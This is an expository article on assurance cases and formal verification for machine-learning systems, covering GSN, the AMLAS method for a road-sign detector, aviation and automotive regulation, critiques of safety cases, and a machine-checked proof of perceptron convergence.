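# Assurance cases for machine-learning systems and the reach of classical formal verification

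## What an assurance case argues and what formal verification proves

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. Engineers call it a safety case when the property is safety, and regulators of transport and medical devices often expect one before they allow a product into service. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or model meets its specification, a mathematically precise statement of what it must do. Such a proof can serve as evidence in an assurance case, and makers of aircraft software already use proofs this way. For machine-learning systems, which learn their behaviour from examples, it is much less clear which parts of the argument a proof can support.

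Published definitions of an assurance case are broadly similar but differ in strictness. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club, requires a reasoned and compelling argument that a system will operate as intended for a defined application in a defined environment. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the international standard on the subject, also requires the argument to be sound, meaning that its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. Because this is hard to guarantee for a physical machine, the standard allows claims to include a statement of uncertainty. For example, one of its sample claims is that the probability of a specific hazard is below 10⁻³ in a year.

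### A small example

Imagine a warehouse cart that drives itself and brakes when its camera software, which has learned from labelled images, reports a person ahead. A much reduced safety case for it might run like this:

- **Top claim:** the cart is acceptably safe to use in this warehouse.
- **Context:** a level floor, indoor lighting, adults on foot, a top speed of 2 metres per second.
- **Assumption:** collisions with people and falling loads are the only hazards.
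- **Claim 1:** the probability that the cart injures someone in a collision is below 10⁻³ a year.
  - **Claim 1a:** when a person is in view within 5 metres, the software reports it at least 99.9% of the time. Evidence: a test on images that the developers kept out of training.
  - **Claim 1b:** after a report, the cart stops within 2 metres. Evidence: brake tests.
  - **Claim 1c:** the controller never commands more than 2 metres per second. Evidence: a formal proof.
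- **Claim 2:** loads stay on the cart. Evidence: none yet.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the early 1990s, turns such an outline into a diagram. Each claim becomes a "goal" in a rectangle. A parallelogram holds a strategy, the reasoning that links a goal to the goals beneath it; here it would read "argument over each hazard". Circles hold "solutions", which are references to evidence. Ovals marked A hold assumptions, which are statements the author deliberately leaves unsupported. Lines with solid arrowheads show support, and lines with hollow ones tie a goal to its context. Claim 2 would get a small hollow diamond, which marks an undeveloped line of argument. The arrows may not form a loop, so no claim can end up supporting itself.

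SCSC points out that drawing the diagram does not make the argument true. Claims 1a, 1b and 1c could all hold and the cart could still hit someone who steps out from behind a shelf one metre ahead. Also, a cart that encounters people a thousand times a year and fails to detect 0.1% of them will miss about one person a year, which is far from 10⁻³ injuries unless nearly all of those people get out of the way. Both faults lie in the step from the sub-claims to claim 1, so proving claim 1c would not fix either. ISO/IEC/IEEE list that step among the places where uncertainty enters a case, along with the relevance of the context and the trustworthiness of the evidence.

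### Proving a short program correct

Claim 1c rests on a program of a few lines. It takes a requested speed v and a maximum m, and returns the speed that the motor will receive:

```
limit_speed(v, m):
    if v > m: return m
    if v < 0: return 0
    return v
```

Its specification consists of a precondition, which must be true when the program starts, and a postcondition, which must be true when it ends. Here the precondition is m ≥ 0, and the postcondition is that the result r satisfies 0 ≤ r ≤ m and equals v whenever v already lies between 0 and m. Goodloe's NASA paper *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* defines a program as functionally correct if, whenever the precondition holds and the program runs, it terminates in a state where the postcondition holds.

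The proof follows the three paths through the code. If v > m, the result is m, which is at least 0 by the precondition, and the second half of the postcondition does not apply because v is out of range. If v ≤ m and v < 0, the result is 0, which is at most m by the precondition. On the last path, v lies between 0 and m, and the program returns it unchanged. The program has no loop, so it always terminates. The proof covers every pair of v and m, not just the pairs a test would try.

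Each part of the specification is needed. Without the precondition, a caller could pass m = −1 and v = 0, and the program would return −1. Without the second half of the postcondition, a program that always returns 0 would satisfy the specification, and the cart would never move.

The proof also has a gap, because it treats v and m as real numbers, while a processor uses floating-point numbers, which include a special value called NaN ("not a number") that results from operations such as 0/0. Every ordering comparison with NaN is false, so if v is NaN, both tests fail and the program sends NaN to the motor. *Verification of the learned model*, guidance by Khlaaf and Ryan at the safety consultancy Adelard, cites a case in which a NaN error caused uncontrolled acceleration. Formal methods are supposed to be sound, meaning that whatever a tool establishes is true of the program's actual executions.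 *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) notes that in practice some tools are sound only for an idealized version of the language, with real numbers in place of floating-point ones, and that a tool's makers must state such limits openly.

For longer programs, engineers leave the case analysis to software. No tool can handle every program, because Rice's theorem, a basic result about computability, rules out a procedure that always decides correctly whether a program behaves as required. Some tools therefore need human help, some accept only certain programs, and some raise false alarms about correct code. These compromises are workable in practice. In the avionics work that Urban and Miné describe, an automatic solver handled 95% of the proof obligations for individual C functions. Another tool, Astrée, checks programs of a few million lines for run-time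 errors such as overflows and invalid array accesses, with very few false alarms.

### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Lean or Isabelle trades full automation for a very expressive logic. A person or an AI model writes the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against the rules of that logic, so nobody has to trust the proof's author.

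The trusted base of a proof is everything it relies on without proving it. For `limit_speed` in Lean, that would include Lean's axioms, its kernel, the translation of the program into Lean's logic, the compiler that turns the program into machine code, and the processor. Further proofs can shrink the base. For example, the C compiler CompCert has a Coq proof that its output behaves like the source code, so long as the source has no undefined behaviour. Its users can rely on that proof instead of trusting a large compiler.

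The largest recent example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on November 20, 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, more than anyone could read. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later on four grounds. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's standard mathematics library. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools had confirmed that the final theorem was exactly that statement. Several kernels had accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the only three axioms the proof uses, all standard in Lean.

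Lean has had bugs, so it helps to check a proof with several kernels. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a bug in one kernel is unlikely to recur in another written in a different language. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), a post from the security company Trail of Bits, shows a tiny bogus proof that Lean marked as checked. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, the version in which Sutherland compiled Alpöge's library. The Riemann proof does not depend on that version alone, because independently written checkers also accepted it. Two of them are themselves formally verified: if one takes set theory for granted, neither can let a bogus proof through.

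The first of the four grounds differs in kind from the others, because whether a formal statement says what people mean by it is a matter of judgment, which a kernel cannot check. OpenAI's 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, ran into this problem. *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, Superinteressante's interview with Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura, describes the logic as impeccable, but mathematicians still argue over whether the proof answers the original question. It seems eligible for the million-dollar prize only through what Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* calls a "controversial loophole". A claim such as "acceptably safe in this warehouse" leaves much more room for dispute than a famous problem with an official wording.

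### Four things one might verify

The subject of a proof about a conventional program is fairly obvious. A proof about a learning system could be about any of at least four things, and a statement that is true of one can be false of the others.

| Object | In the cart | A statement one might try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | The procedure that turns labelled images into a trained model | Training ends after finitely many steps |
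| Trained model | The fixed function from an image to "person" or "no person" | No small change to this particular image changes the answer |
| Program that runs the model | The compiled code on the cart's computer | The code never reads outside its arrays |
| Whole system | Cart, camera, brakes, floor and people | The cart stops before it reaches anyone in view |

A faultless learning algorithm will produce a bad model from mislabelled images. The code around a good model can also be faulty. Khlaaf and Ryan ran a commercial bug finder over the source code of YOLO, a widely used object-recognition network, and found many unchecked calls that release memory. Such a call could leave the network with plausible but incorrect weights (the numbers set during training).

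The metatheory of a learning algorithm consists of theorems about whether training converges, how fast it converges, and how well the trained model generalizes, or performs on new data from the same source as the training data. Such theorems cover every model that the algorithm might produce. Let A be the algorithm, S a training set of n labelled examples from a probability distribution D, and h = A(S) the trained model. The error of h is the probability that h gives the wrong answer on a new example from D. A typical theorem has this form: for every D, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of S, the error of A(S) is at most B. Here δ is a small number that the user picks, and B is a bound that one can calculate from n, δ and the model's mistakes on S.

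The phrase "over the choice of S" relies on the unstated assumption that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn independently from one fixed distribution D. The cart's data easily violate this assumption. Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly the same picture, so ten thousand frames from one afternoon provide much less information than ten thousand independent examples. D itself changes in December, when the staff put on winter coats. A proof assistant can check that the theorem follows from the assumption, but checking that the assumption holds in the warehouse takes evidence from the warehouse. Until someone found that evidence, the GSN diagram would show the assumption in an oval marked A.

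Some algorithms have a settled theory of how they behave. For example, the perceptron, an early and very simple classifier, has a convergence proof short enough for a textbook. There is no comparably complete theory for deep networks, the many-layered models that the cart's camera would use.

### Why learning strains the method

Classical verification assumes that engineers can determine what a system does from how they designed and built it. For a learning system, Khlaaf and Ryan write, the design determines how the system learns but not what it will learn. Reading a neural network's source code doesn't help much either, because it is mostly matrix multiplication, and the same code with different weights would recognize birds instead of warehouse staff.

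The larger difficulty is deciding what to prove. Goodloe uses the term "actionable specification" for requirements precise enough to check a system against, and thinks conventional assurance depends on having them. In machine learning, he argues, "the data is the algorithm", and for tasks such as perception a large set of examples may be the only specification. He asks what a specification of a hummingbird or a cardinal would look like. One could require a person detector to label every training image correctly. That requirement is precise but useless, because a lookup table that stores the training images with their labels and answers "no person" to everything else would satisfy it.

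Researchers have therefore concentrated on the properties they can write down, above all local robustness, which means that no small change to a given input changes the model's decision. Goodloe says it is popular partly because few alternatives exist. Khlaaf and Ryan doubt that it supports any claim an assurance case would need, since nobody can list in advance all the inputs around which the model should be stable. Their doubt is justified for the cart, because robustness at a thousand test images does not establish claim 1a, which is about whatever images the camera captures in future. Urban and Miné report that most of the methods they reviewed apply to networks after training, and they call training and data preparation critical but often neglected.

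Using machine learning does not by itself make a component hard to specify. Goodloe gives the example of an aircraft fuel management system in which a learned component replaces conventional software to save computing resources. Engineers already knew how to specify that task, and they can use the same specification for the learned version.

Formal verification used to be too expensive for most software. In the Superinteressante interview, de Moura recalls that during his years at Microsoft, proving software free of bugs cost ten times as much as building it, so it was worthwhile only in critical areas such as cryptography. That is changing quickly. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had a five-year project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, and in 2026 AI completed the formalization in 11 days. As proofs get cheaper, the limits on what they can establish in principle matter more.

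A classical proof has the form: if the assumptions Γ hold, then the object O satisfies the specification φ. ISO/IEC/IEEE require each item of evidence to record its scope, uncertainty and assumptions. For a proof, O is the scope, Γ contains the assumptions, and most of the uncertainty is in the trusted base. A proof is enough for a claim in an assurance case when O is the thing the claim is about and φ, read in the context of the case, amounts to the claim, provided that Γ is supported and the trusted base is accepted. Claim 1c comes close to meeting these conditions once someone has dealt with NaN and the compiler. Claim 1a does not meet them, because nobody has a formula for "person" to use in φ. Claim 1 is a probability, so any proof of it would need assumptions about how often people walk in front of the cart and how they behave when they do. The question for a system that learns is which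 claims are like 1c.

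## How an assurance case for a learned component is built

The warehouse cart's safety case had a single claim about its camera software. A full case for a learned component has more than thirty, covering everything from the training images to the chip that runs the model. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for working out these claims, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which the University of York developed. Its six stages are scoping, requirements, data, model learning, verification and deployment. For each stage, AMLAS supplies a GSN diagram with blanks, which engineers fill in with their own component, documents and test results as they develop the model. A bad result at one stage can send them back to an earlier one. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*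 (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) had already provided argument templates of this kind, but Paterson and colleagues object that such templates gave no guidance on how to connect the argument to the daily work of developing a model.

AMLAS is meant for models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and then stay fixed. It does not target generative models such as large language models, and it lists reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, among the techniques that need further work.

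Their running example is a hypothetical road-sign detector for a self-driving car. The detector takes frames from a video camera, draws a box around each object it finds, and labels the object. Other software tracks the objects and decides when to brake. The detector can cause harm by missing a stop sign, or by putting a real sign in the wrong place, so that a car on a motorway stops for a sign that applies only to the exit.

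### From a missed stop sign to a number

The top claim, from the scoping stage, is that the detector satisfies its safety requirements in the environment where the car will drive. Descriptions of the environment, the vehicle and the detector give the claim its context. The case assumes that the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle identified the right requirements for the detector.

To turn "obey stop signs" into a requirement on the detector, those engineers first decide how many signs a car may miss in 1,000 miles, for example by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They then work out how many signs it will encounter, how many frames the camera will take of each, and how many detections the braking software needs before it acts. The resulting requirement has three parts. The detector must detect any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames taken within 80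 metres of the sign, a distance determined by the car's top speed and worst-case braking. The probability that it reports a sign that isn't there must be below 1% in each frame. It must also place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

These numbers are precise, but they still leave room for mistakes. At 30 miles an hour a car covers 80 metres in about 6 seconds, during which a camera running at 30 frames a second takes about 180 pictures. If the detector misses nine scattered frames, the car will still stop. But a detector that recognizes 19 signs in every frame and the twentieth in none will also score 95% if the tester pools all the frames, and the car will drive through one stop sign in 20. The words "any stop sign" probably exclude that reading, but a careless test would not. At 30 frames a second, the 1% limit allows a false stop sign about every three seconds, which is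 reasonable only if the braking software ignores isolated detections.

In the requirements stage, engineers translate all this into quantities that machine-learning developers can measure. They claim that the new requirements are a valid development of the old ones, and support this with a review by domain experts or a simulation in which the new requirements hold and the engineers watch what the vehicle does. AMLAS expects at least one requirement on performance and one on robustness. In the example, the performance requirement is a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. Mean average precision is a standard score between 0 and 1 that combines the share of real signs found, the share of reports that are correct, and how well the boxes fit. The robustness requirement is that the score stays at 0.90 or above across listed levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration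 and damage to the sign.

Translating the three original requirements into a threshold of 0.90 on average precision weakens at least one of them. The scoping stage called for the detector to find 95% of the signs, but a detector that finds 91%, draws accurate boxes and never raises a false alarm has an average precision of 0.91 and passes. Paterson and colleagues tell engineers to show that the threshold guarantees all three requirements, but a threshold of 0.90 cannot guarantee the 95% requirement. Whether one numerical requirement implies another is a mathematical question that does not depend on the inner workings of a neural network. An ordinary proof would therefore help at this step, even though AMLAS reserves formal verification for a later stage.

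### Data and training

The claim of the data stage is that the data are sufficient for developing and verifying the model. Engineers support it by arguing first that they have set the right requirements for the data, and then that the data meet them. The requirements fall under four criteria:

| Criterion | Meaning | Requirement in the example | What the developers do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
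| Relevance | The data represent the vehicle and the place where it will operate | All signs in the images occur on UK roads | The images come from Germany, so they remove those with irrelevant signs |
| Completeness | The data cover the conditions in the robustness requirement | There are samples for every viable combination of conditions | They find too few images of heavy rain and add synthetic ones |
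| Accuracy | Measurement, processing and labelling errors stay within limits | Each box encloses the whole stop sign, even where something hides part of it | They train the labellers and check a random sample of boxes |
| Balance | Every class has enough samples | Each sign in the Highway Code has the same number of samples | They merge rare wildlife warnings into one class and discard surplus speed-limit signs |

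The evidence is a report for each criterion and a log of how the team collected and altered the data. A simple program could check some of this. For example, the six robustness conditions have three or four levels each, which makes 1,728 combinations, including impossible ones, and a program can count the images for each. Relevance is much harder to check. The images in the example must also be "sufficiently representative" of those from the car's own camera. The supporting argument is that the two cameras perform comparably and have the same resolution, and engineers have to judge whether that is enough.

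Balancing the classes and adding synthetic rain probably improve the detector, but the training set is then no longer a random sample of what the car will see. A generalization theorem that relies on the i.i.d. assumption therefore does not directly apply to it.

The team divides its data into three sets. Developers train and tune the model on the first and compare finished candidates on the second, the internal test data. Other people collect and manage the third, the verification data, which the developers are not allowed to see.

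In the model learning stage, the claim is that the team's development process is sufficient. The evidence is the internal test results and a development log that records each choice and the reason for it. In the example, the developers choose the YOLO network because others have used it successfully for driving. This is the network in whose source code Khlaaf and Ryan found memory faults. The developers start from weights that came from an autonomous truck. Training involves chance, so every run produces a different model. From the candidates that meet the 95% and 1% requirements on the internal test data, the developers pick one that no other candidate beats on both missed signs and false alarms.

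A theorem about the learning algorithm would belong at this stage, where it could support the claim that the development process is appropriate, but the example contains none. Its log is evidence only that YOLO worked in similar projects and that certain training techniques raised the score. When many candidates are compared on one test set, the best one's score is probably due partly to luck, which is a good reason to test that candidate again on fresh data.

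### Verification, with an optional proof

The verification stage must show that the model meets the requirements on inputs not used in its development. The main evidence is test results, along with arguments that the test images are hard enough and that the test computer resembles the one in the car. Unlike training data, verification data need not be balanced. Paterson and colleagues want testers to collect it with an "adversarial mindset", looking for realistic cases that the model is likely to get wrong. In the example, the testers add pictures of half-hidden signs in fog and poor light.

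No set of tests covers every situation on the road. AMLAS therefore allows a second, optional branch beside testing, in which formal verification shows that the model has some mathematically specified property. A team that uses this branch has to support three statements:

- The formal property captures what the safety requirement was meant to achieve in the operating environment.
- The tool has proved the property.
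- The mathematical model that the tool analysed represents the trained model and its environment well enough.

A proof tool can supply only the second of these three. The first and third are the general conditions for using a proof in an assurance case, applied to a network.

The example uses the tool DeepCert to check how fog affects the detector. Engineers describe fog mathematically, with ε as its strength, and combine this description with the network. The tool can then verify that no fog weaker than a given ε causes a misclassification on any image in the verification set. In an illustrative graph, the detector keeps its score of 0.90 until ε reaches 0.5. If fog in normal operation stays below that level, the team can argue that the detector is robust to it.

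Such a proof covers every strength of fog up to the limit, but only for the images in the verification set. The formula also has to resemble real fog, and someone has to convert ε = 0.5 into metres of visibility. Both tasks need evidence from outside the proof tool, such as weather records and photographs.

Paterson and colleagues do not rely on this branch, for several reasons. Engineers find it difficult to express safety requirements as properties that a tool can handle. The calculations take a lot of computing power, and current methods do not scale to many of the networks used in industry. The most successful application has been local robustness, but a mathematically small change to an input may mean little for safety.

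In 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace reported encouraging results for a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment, for use in maintenance on the ground. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, formal methods and supporting statistics produced concrete evidence about the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour. But the partners list high-dimensional models as a problem for further research. Camera images are an extreme case, since a single frame of HD video contains more than 6 million values, though developers usually shrink it first.

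### Deployment

Even a well-tested model can behave differently in the car. In the last stage, the team argues that the detector still meets its safety requirements once installed, using hardware checks, integration tests and a log of assumptions about the finished system as evidence. In the example, the car's computer needs a lighter version of the software library, which stores the weights at lower precision. The detector with rounded weights must still meet the three original numbers, so the team reruns its verification on the car's hardware. A fog proof for the original weights would not automatically hold for the rounded ones.

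The case also has to remain valid after launch. Paterson and colleagues distinguish between monitoring the model, which can trigger a switch to a backup when performance drops, and monitoring the wider setting, which can show that the requirements were incomplete. Monitoring of the wider setting showed this for a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. In use, the system could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. Its developers had not listed this as a hazard and had to revisit their analysis.

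### What regulators and standards ask for

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules have two versions, UN Regulation 185 and a Global Technical Regulation, for countries under two different international agreements. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) describes the final text of UN Regulation 185. The rules take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

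These rules require manufacturers to submit an assurance case, with claims, arguments and evidence that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk, according to an account of the draft in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Manufacturers must also show that their simulations are credible, submit their safety management to audits, and report serious incidents. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the required validation as simulation, track tests and road tests. Formal proof is not on that list, although a manufacturer could presumably cite one in the assurance case. Guidance on suitable evidence was still a draft in spring 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) mentions a revision due in September.

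Two other documents for road vehicles call for a case. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is built around one. It leaves the choice of evidence largely to the developer, so a proof can count if the developer can show it is relevant. ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification from 2024 on AI in road vehicles, calls for an "assurance argument" for the AI system. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies the specification to an object detector, much as the York researchers do with AMLAS.

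In aviation, EASA presents similar material as a numbered list of objectives for applicants. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, also suggests how to meet each one. Some objectives go further than AMLAS, such as the one to provide quantifiable bounds on generalization. EASA concedes that the known bounds for large neural networks are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of training data, and suggests using bounds based on a large separate test set for now. Applicants should also analyse how much the trained model changes when some of the training data is replaced or training starts from different random weights. EASA does not yet accept systems that continue to learn in operation.

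EASA calls formal methods promising for assessing robustness in bad conditions, but limited to local evaluations. It expects more of them after training, when engineers convert and optimize a model to run on the aircraft's hardware and must check that this has not damaged the properties they care about. EASA expects that specific methods, such as formal ones, will be necessary for that check. The difference makes sense because proving a conversion correct doesn't require a formula for a runway or a stop sign. The trained model itself serves as the specification, and the converted model only has to give the same answers within a stated tolerance.

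The concept paper is guidance, and binding rules are still some way off. EASA published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI on November 10, 2025 (EASA, 2026). They cover supervised and unsupervised learning and leave generative AI for later (Avionics and Testing Innovations, *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*). By September 2026 the comment period had closed, but EASA had not published its responses (AVweb, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also released a draft of Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that may operate without a human present (EASA, 2026).

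According to the same summary, EASA wants the effort of qualifying an AI tool to depend on how far people rely on its output. A tool may need no qualification if all its output is fully and independently verified. An AI model that writes proofs for a separate checker would seem to meet that condition, though the checker itself would then need scrutiny.

Manufacturers will also need an industry standard for developing learned components for aircraft. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been working on one, called ARP6983/ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. In slides from August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) planned to publish the standard in June 2026, but the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gave a target of December 31, 2026. The role of proof in conventional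 avionics software was settled much earlier. EUROCAE's *Formal methods supplement to ED-12C and ED-109A* (2012) explains how using formal methods changes the verification process and what evidence engineers can obtain from them. A draft international specification now covers formal methods for AI systems in general. According to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3*, it includes them in a kind of analysis that complements testing but does not replace it.

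### Whether assurance cases make systems safer

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The people who wrote it assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they came to treat the work as paperwork. They missed the most important dangers and left many of the hazards they listed open or unclassified. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and clearer, writing them in-house and renaming them "risk cases".

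Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the format is partly to blame. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that confirmation bias will lead people who have to show that a system is safe to look for evidence that it is and discount the rest. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in hazard analysis.

AMLAS offers partial protection, because its verification data come from people who are independent of the developers and are looking for failures. But most of its other claims are positive, such as that the data are "sufficient" or the model type "appropriate", and much of the evidence for them is a log the developers wrote. Formal proof doesn't remove the problem either, because people still choose which property to prove. A team that has proved robustness to simulated fog on a few hundred images may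 be tempted to present this as robustness to fog.

Robin Bloomfield, who co-wrote the 2021 templates, and the computer scientist John Rushby responded to such concerns with *Assurance 2.0* (2020). It requires the people building a case to record "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false or an inference might fail. They must then refute each one, change the case, or openly accept the remaining doubt. The case is finished when they can justify believing that no further information would change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby also want evidence that discriminates between a claim and its opposite, since a test that a bad detector would also pass is weak evidence that a detector is good.

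In the road-sign example, the developers removed signs that do not occur in Britain from the German images. A critic could still point out that German signs mostly stand on the right of the road and British ones on the left, so the detector may have learned to expect them on the wrong side. Under AMLAS, the team might or might not consider this when it validates its data. Under Assurance 2.0, the team would record the objection in the case as a defeater of the relevance claim and would have to answer it, for example with tests on British roads.

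Bloomfield and Rushby also prefer steps in which the sub-claims logically imply the claim above them, with any extra conditions stated as separate claims. A team arguing this way from an average precision of 0.90 to detection in 95% of frames would have to state that the first guarantees the second, and a single counterexample could refute that. A proof assistant could help with such steps, but it could not identify defeaters that nobody wrote down. A team that only wants approval can list weak defeaters and refute them all, so the approach still needs critics who have no stake in the product.

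Evidence that assurance cases reduce accidents is thin. Leveson complained in 2011 that most of the literature explained how to prepare a safety case without examining whether it was effective. In *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), written for NASA, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 sources, interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners, and identified seven claimed benefits of assurance cases. Support for these benefits came mostly from experience and expert judgment, with few measurements.

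Teams have applied AMLAS in case studies of emergency braking for pedestrians, a wildfire alert system, and software that recommends treatment for sepsis. In the sepsis project, doctors, developers and safety engineers had to agree on which treatments would count as unsafe, which was valuable in itself. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating whether the method is feasible and produces clear safety cases, but they do not plan to study accident rates. A direct test would have to compare similar products with and without a safety case, and where regulators require safety cases, there are no products without one.

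## A learning algorithm verified in full: the perceptron

The road-sign case contained no theorem about its learning algorithm, but engineers could cite one for the perceptron. This algorithm, which Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957 as a model of the brain, learns to sort inputs into two classes. In the early 1960s several mathematicians proved that its training always ends if the data meet one condition. *Verified Perceptron Convergence Theorem* (Murphy, Gray and Stewart, 2017) gave the first machine-checked proof of this result, for an executable program.

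### The update rule

The warehouse cart could have a second learned component that uses a load's width and height to predict whether it will tip over. This component would support claim 2 of the safety case, that loads stay on the cart. Each training example consists of an input x, here the pair (width, height), and a label y, which is +1 for a load that tipped in a trial and −1 for one that did not.

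The perceptron stores one weight for each entry of x. It multiplies each entry by its weight and adds the results to get the dot product w·x, whose sign is the prediction. Most versions also add a constant, called the bias, to this sum. The bias is equivalent to the weight of an extra input that always equals 1.

Training goes through the examples one at a time. If y(w·x) is positive, the prediction is right and the weights stay the same. If it is zero or negative, the perceptron has made a mistake and replaces w with w + yx, which pushes w·x towards the correct sign. The program repeats this until a full pass through the data produces no mistakes.

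Suppose the training set has two loads. One is 0.6 metres wide and 0.8 metres high and tipped, so its label is +1. The other is 0.8 metres wide and 0.6 metres high and did not tip, so its label is −1. Starting from zero weights, the sum for the first load is 0, which counts as a mistake, so the perceptron adds the load's width and height to the weights, giving (0.6, 0.8). The second load's sum is then 0.96, which has the wrong sign, so the perceptron subtracts that load's width and height and arrives at (−0.2, 0.2). With these weights the sums are 0.04 and −0.04, both correct, and training ends after one more pass. The learned rule is that a load tips if it is taller than it is wide.

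The condition on the data is linear separability, which requires that some choice of weights classify every training example correctly, with none exactly on the boundary. With two measurements and a bias, this means a straight line can divide the loads that tipped from those that did not.

### Why training ends

Let w\* be a weight vector of length 1 that separates the data. The margin γ is the smallest value of y(w\*·x) among the training examples, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. Let R be the length of the longest input. Training starts from zero weights, and the proof bounds the squared length of the weights, ‖w‖², from below and above after k mistakes.

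Each mistake adds yx to w and so raises w·w\* by at least γ. After k mistakes, w·w\* is at least kγ. Since w\* has length 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that w·w\* is at most the length of w. This gives the lower bound ‖w‖² ≥ γ²k².

The upper bound comes from multiplying out the update:

‖w + yx‖² = ‖w‖² + 2y(w·x) + ‖x‖²

The middle term is never positive, because the perceptron changes its weights only when y(w·x) is zero or negative. The last term is at most R². Each mistake therefore adds at most R² to the squared length, and after k mistakes ‖w‖² is at most R²k.

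Writing A for γ² and C for R² gives

Ak² ≤ ‖w‖² ≤ Ck, and therefore k ≤ C/A = (R/γ)².

If no input is longer than 1 and the margin is 0.1, then A is 0.01 and C is 1. After 50 mistakes, the squared length of the weight vector is between 25 and 50. After 100 mistakes, both bounds equal 100. The perceptron can't make a 101st mistake, because the squared length would have to be at least 102.01 and at most 101. Halving the margin lowers A to 0.0025 and raises the limit to 400 mistakes. Every pass except the last contains a mistake, so training takes at most 101 passes with the original margin and 401 with the smaller one.

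Freund and Schapire give this short proof in *Large Margin Classification Using the Perceptron Algorithm* (1998) and point out that the limit does not depend on how many measurements each input has. Nor does it depend on the number of examples. A bias does affect the limit, because its constant input of 1 counts towards R. Inputs of length 1 then have a squared length of 2, so a margin of 0.1 allows up to 200 mistakes. The limit is a worst case. For the two loads above it is 50, but the perceptron made two mistakes.

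Murphy and colleagues prove a slightly more general version, in which training can start from any weights w₀ and the separator w\* can have any length. They apply the same argument to the change in the weights, w − w₀. A becomes the squared margin divided by the squared length of w\*, and C becomes M − 2μ, where M is the largest squared length of an input and μ is the smallest value of y(w₀·x).

All these limits depend on a separator that nobody knows before training. Murphy and colleagues' proof calculates an explicit limit from a given separator, but a team that already had a separator would have no reason to train. In practice, the theorem guarantees that training will end, but the team can't use it to calculate when.

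### From the textbook to Coq

Coq generally accepts only functions that always terminate, so it does not accept the perceptron's loop unchanged. Murphy and colleagues gave their program an extra input called "fuel", which limits the number of passes. If the fuel runs out, the program returns nothing. Their theorem has two parts. First, for every separable training set and every starting point, there is an amount of fuel E₀ such that the program returns the same weights with E₀ or any larger amount. Second, whenever the program returns weights, they classify every training example correctly. The second part is easy to prove because the program returns weights only after a pass without mistakes.

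They used exact fractions instead of real or floating-point numbers, so the program never rounds. They also needed no axioms beyond Coq's own logic.

The textbook argument counts mistakes, but the program returns only its final weights. To connect the two, Murphy and colleagues wrote a version that returns the list of examples it got wrong, and an intermediate version that returns both the list and the weights. They proved that if extra fuel no longer lengthens the list, the intermediate version stops with that list. They also proved that the intermediate version stops with given weights exactly when the original stops with the same weights. Applying the inequality Ak² ≤ Ck to the length of the list then limits the running time of the original program. Proving that one version of a program behaves like another that is easier to reason about is called refinement.

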